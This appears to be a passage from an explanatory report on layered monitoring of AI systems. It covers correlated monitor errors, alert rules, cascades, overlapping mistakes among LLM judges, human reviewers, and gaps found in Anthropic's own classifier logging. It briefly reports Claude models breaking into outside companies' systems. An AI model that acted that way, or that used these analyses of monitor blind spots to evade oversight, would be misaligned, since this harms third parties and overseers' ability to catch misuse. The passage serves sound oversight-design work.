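If each monitor misses 20% of cases, the first term is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. Both monitors miss 4% of cases if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, adding the second monitor reduces misses only from 20% to 16.8% (0.04 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.168).

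An operator must also decide what to do when the monitors disagree. The table uses the earlier example of a service with 1,000,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful. Each monitor has 80% coverage and a 1% false-positive rate. For simplicity, the correlation between monitors is the same for misses and false alarms.

| Rule | Correlation | Harmful conversations caught | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
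| One monitor alone | n/a | 80 | 9,999 |
| Alert if either flags | 0 | 96 | 19,898 |
| Alert if either flags | 0.8 | 83 | 11,979 |
| Alert only if both flag | 0 | 64 | 100 |
| Alert only if both flag | 0.8 | 77 | 8,019 |

Accepting either monitor's flag raises both coverage and false alarms. Requiring both flags reduces both, and if the monitors' errors are independent, it cuts false alarms by 99% but misses 16 more harmful conversations. Neither rule changes much if the two monitors nearly always agree. Because an operator could also raise coverage by lowering one monitor's threshold, a second monitor is useful only if it improves coverage at the same false-positive rate. The test on stored exchanges was designed to show this improvement.

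A cascade is closer to requiring both flags, because the second stage examines only what the first flags. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one that Anthropic used after Claude models broke into outside companies' systems. A scan that took little compute searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that had them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because its transcript was not in the set Anthropic had assembled, so a better second stage would not have found it.

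Monitors can also fail together for reasons unrelated to what they read. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. The setting that stopped the classifiers from blocking also turned off the log of what they flagged. Blocking and later review were meant to be separate layers, but they failed together because the review had no records that might have revealed the gap.

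### Language models that make the same mistakes

Companies often guard one language model with another, so it matters how far such models' errors overlap. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score that allows for the fact that accurate models will agree often anyway. In simplified form, it is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

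If two models each got 90% of four-option questions right and their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and would pick the same wrong option on about 0.3%, for an expected agreement of 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46.

Goel and colleagues had language models judge other models' answers and found that the judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. They also found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. An upgraded text monitor may therefore miss less, but other strong models may be more likely to miss what it still misses. The experiments used general test questions, so they don't show how much models' mistakes would overlap on misuse or sabotage.

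This is a good argument for making the second monitor a different kind, such as a probe. But a probe's independence depends on how it was trained. The probe in the stored-exchange test learned from the scores of a classifier Anthropic had built from Claude Sonnet 4, the same model whose activations the probe read. The probe may well be less misled by wording than a text classifier, but it could still reproduce that classifier's errors about what counts as dangerous. The lower correlation between its scores and the Haiku classifier's is encouraging, but doesn't show that the two would miss different cases of an unfamiliar kind of misuse.

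### What a human reviewer adds

People are the other source of different errors. In 2022, Mark Steyvers and colleagues had people and neural networks classify the same difficult images to study when combining a person's judgment with a classifier's is better than combining two people's or two classifiers'. The mixed pair could do better even when one member was clearly less accurate, as long as the accuracy gap stayed within a limit. That limit was larger when the correlation between the two members' confidence was lower. Asking people how confident they were also improved the combined result.

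A simple model shows why such a limit exists. Suppose each reviewer, human or machine, gives every case a score, and the scores form a bell curve with the same spread for harmful and harmless cases. Let d₁ be how far apart the two averages are for the better reviewer, in standard deviations, and d₂ the same for the weaker one. If r is the correlation between their scores within each group, the best weighted sum separates the groups by

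d = √(d₁² + (d₂ − r·d₁)² / (1 − r²)).

The weaker reviewer adds nothing when d₂ equals r·d₁. The table shows coverage at a 1% false-positive rate for d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 1.2.

| | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Weaker reviewer alone | 13% |
| Better reviewer alone | 37% |
| Both, correlation 0.6 | 37% |
| Both, correlation 0.3 | 41% |
| Both, uncorrelated | 50% |

A reviewer who catches only 13% of cases alone can raise the total caught from 37% to 50% if the other check misses all of those cases, or add nothing if the other check already catches them.

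This is compatible with the meta-analysis in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, because the theory assumes that each side judges separately and that a sensible formula combines the results. In practice, people often see the AI's answer first and then decide how far to follow it. Automation bias makes their errors resemble the machine's, and nothing ensures that they give its answer the right weight. A reviewer who opens an alert knowing that Claude has marked it urgent is in much the same position.

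Humans do only a tiny share of this work. When Anthropic discovered that its classifiers had been off on the contractor platforms, it had to check about 133 million exchanges. Claude Sonnet 5 screened the human side of these exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, The Next Web reports. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the 62, plus 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Because they read only transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged, they could identify its false alarms but not any misuse it had missed.

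Reading unflagged exchanges at random would not have helped much either. If staff had read 3,000 of them and found no misuse, the true rate could still have been about 0.1%, or 133,000 exchanges. People can find rare misuse far more easily by checking the extra exchanges flagged by a second monitor that makes different mistakes.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, treats the company's ability to oversee and intervene in what AI agents do on its systems as something to measure and publish, alongside how much AI research AI performs and how the company uses its computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that agents increasingly hand dozens of tasks to further agents, raising the worry that people will gradually stop making the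 consequential decisions. A company could review a large share of its agents' actions and still catch few of the serious problems, so it needs to measure coverage as well as how much it reviews. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access like that of its internal risk teams, to verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor the figures. These evaluators could check the judgments of both Claude and Anthropic.
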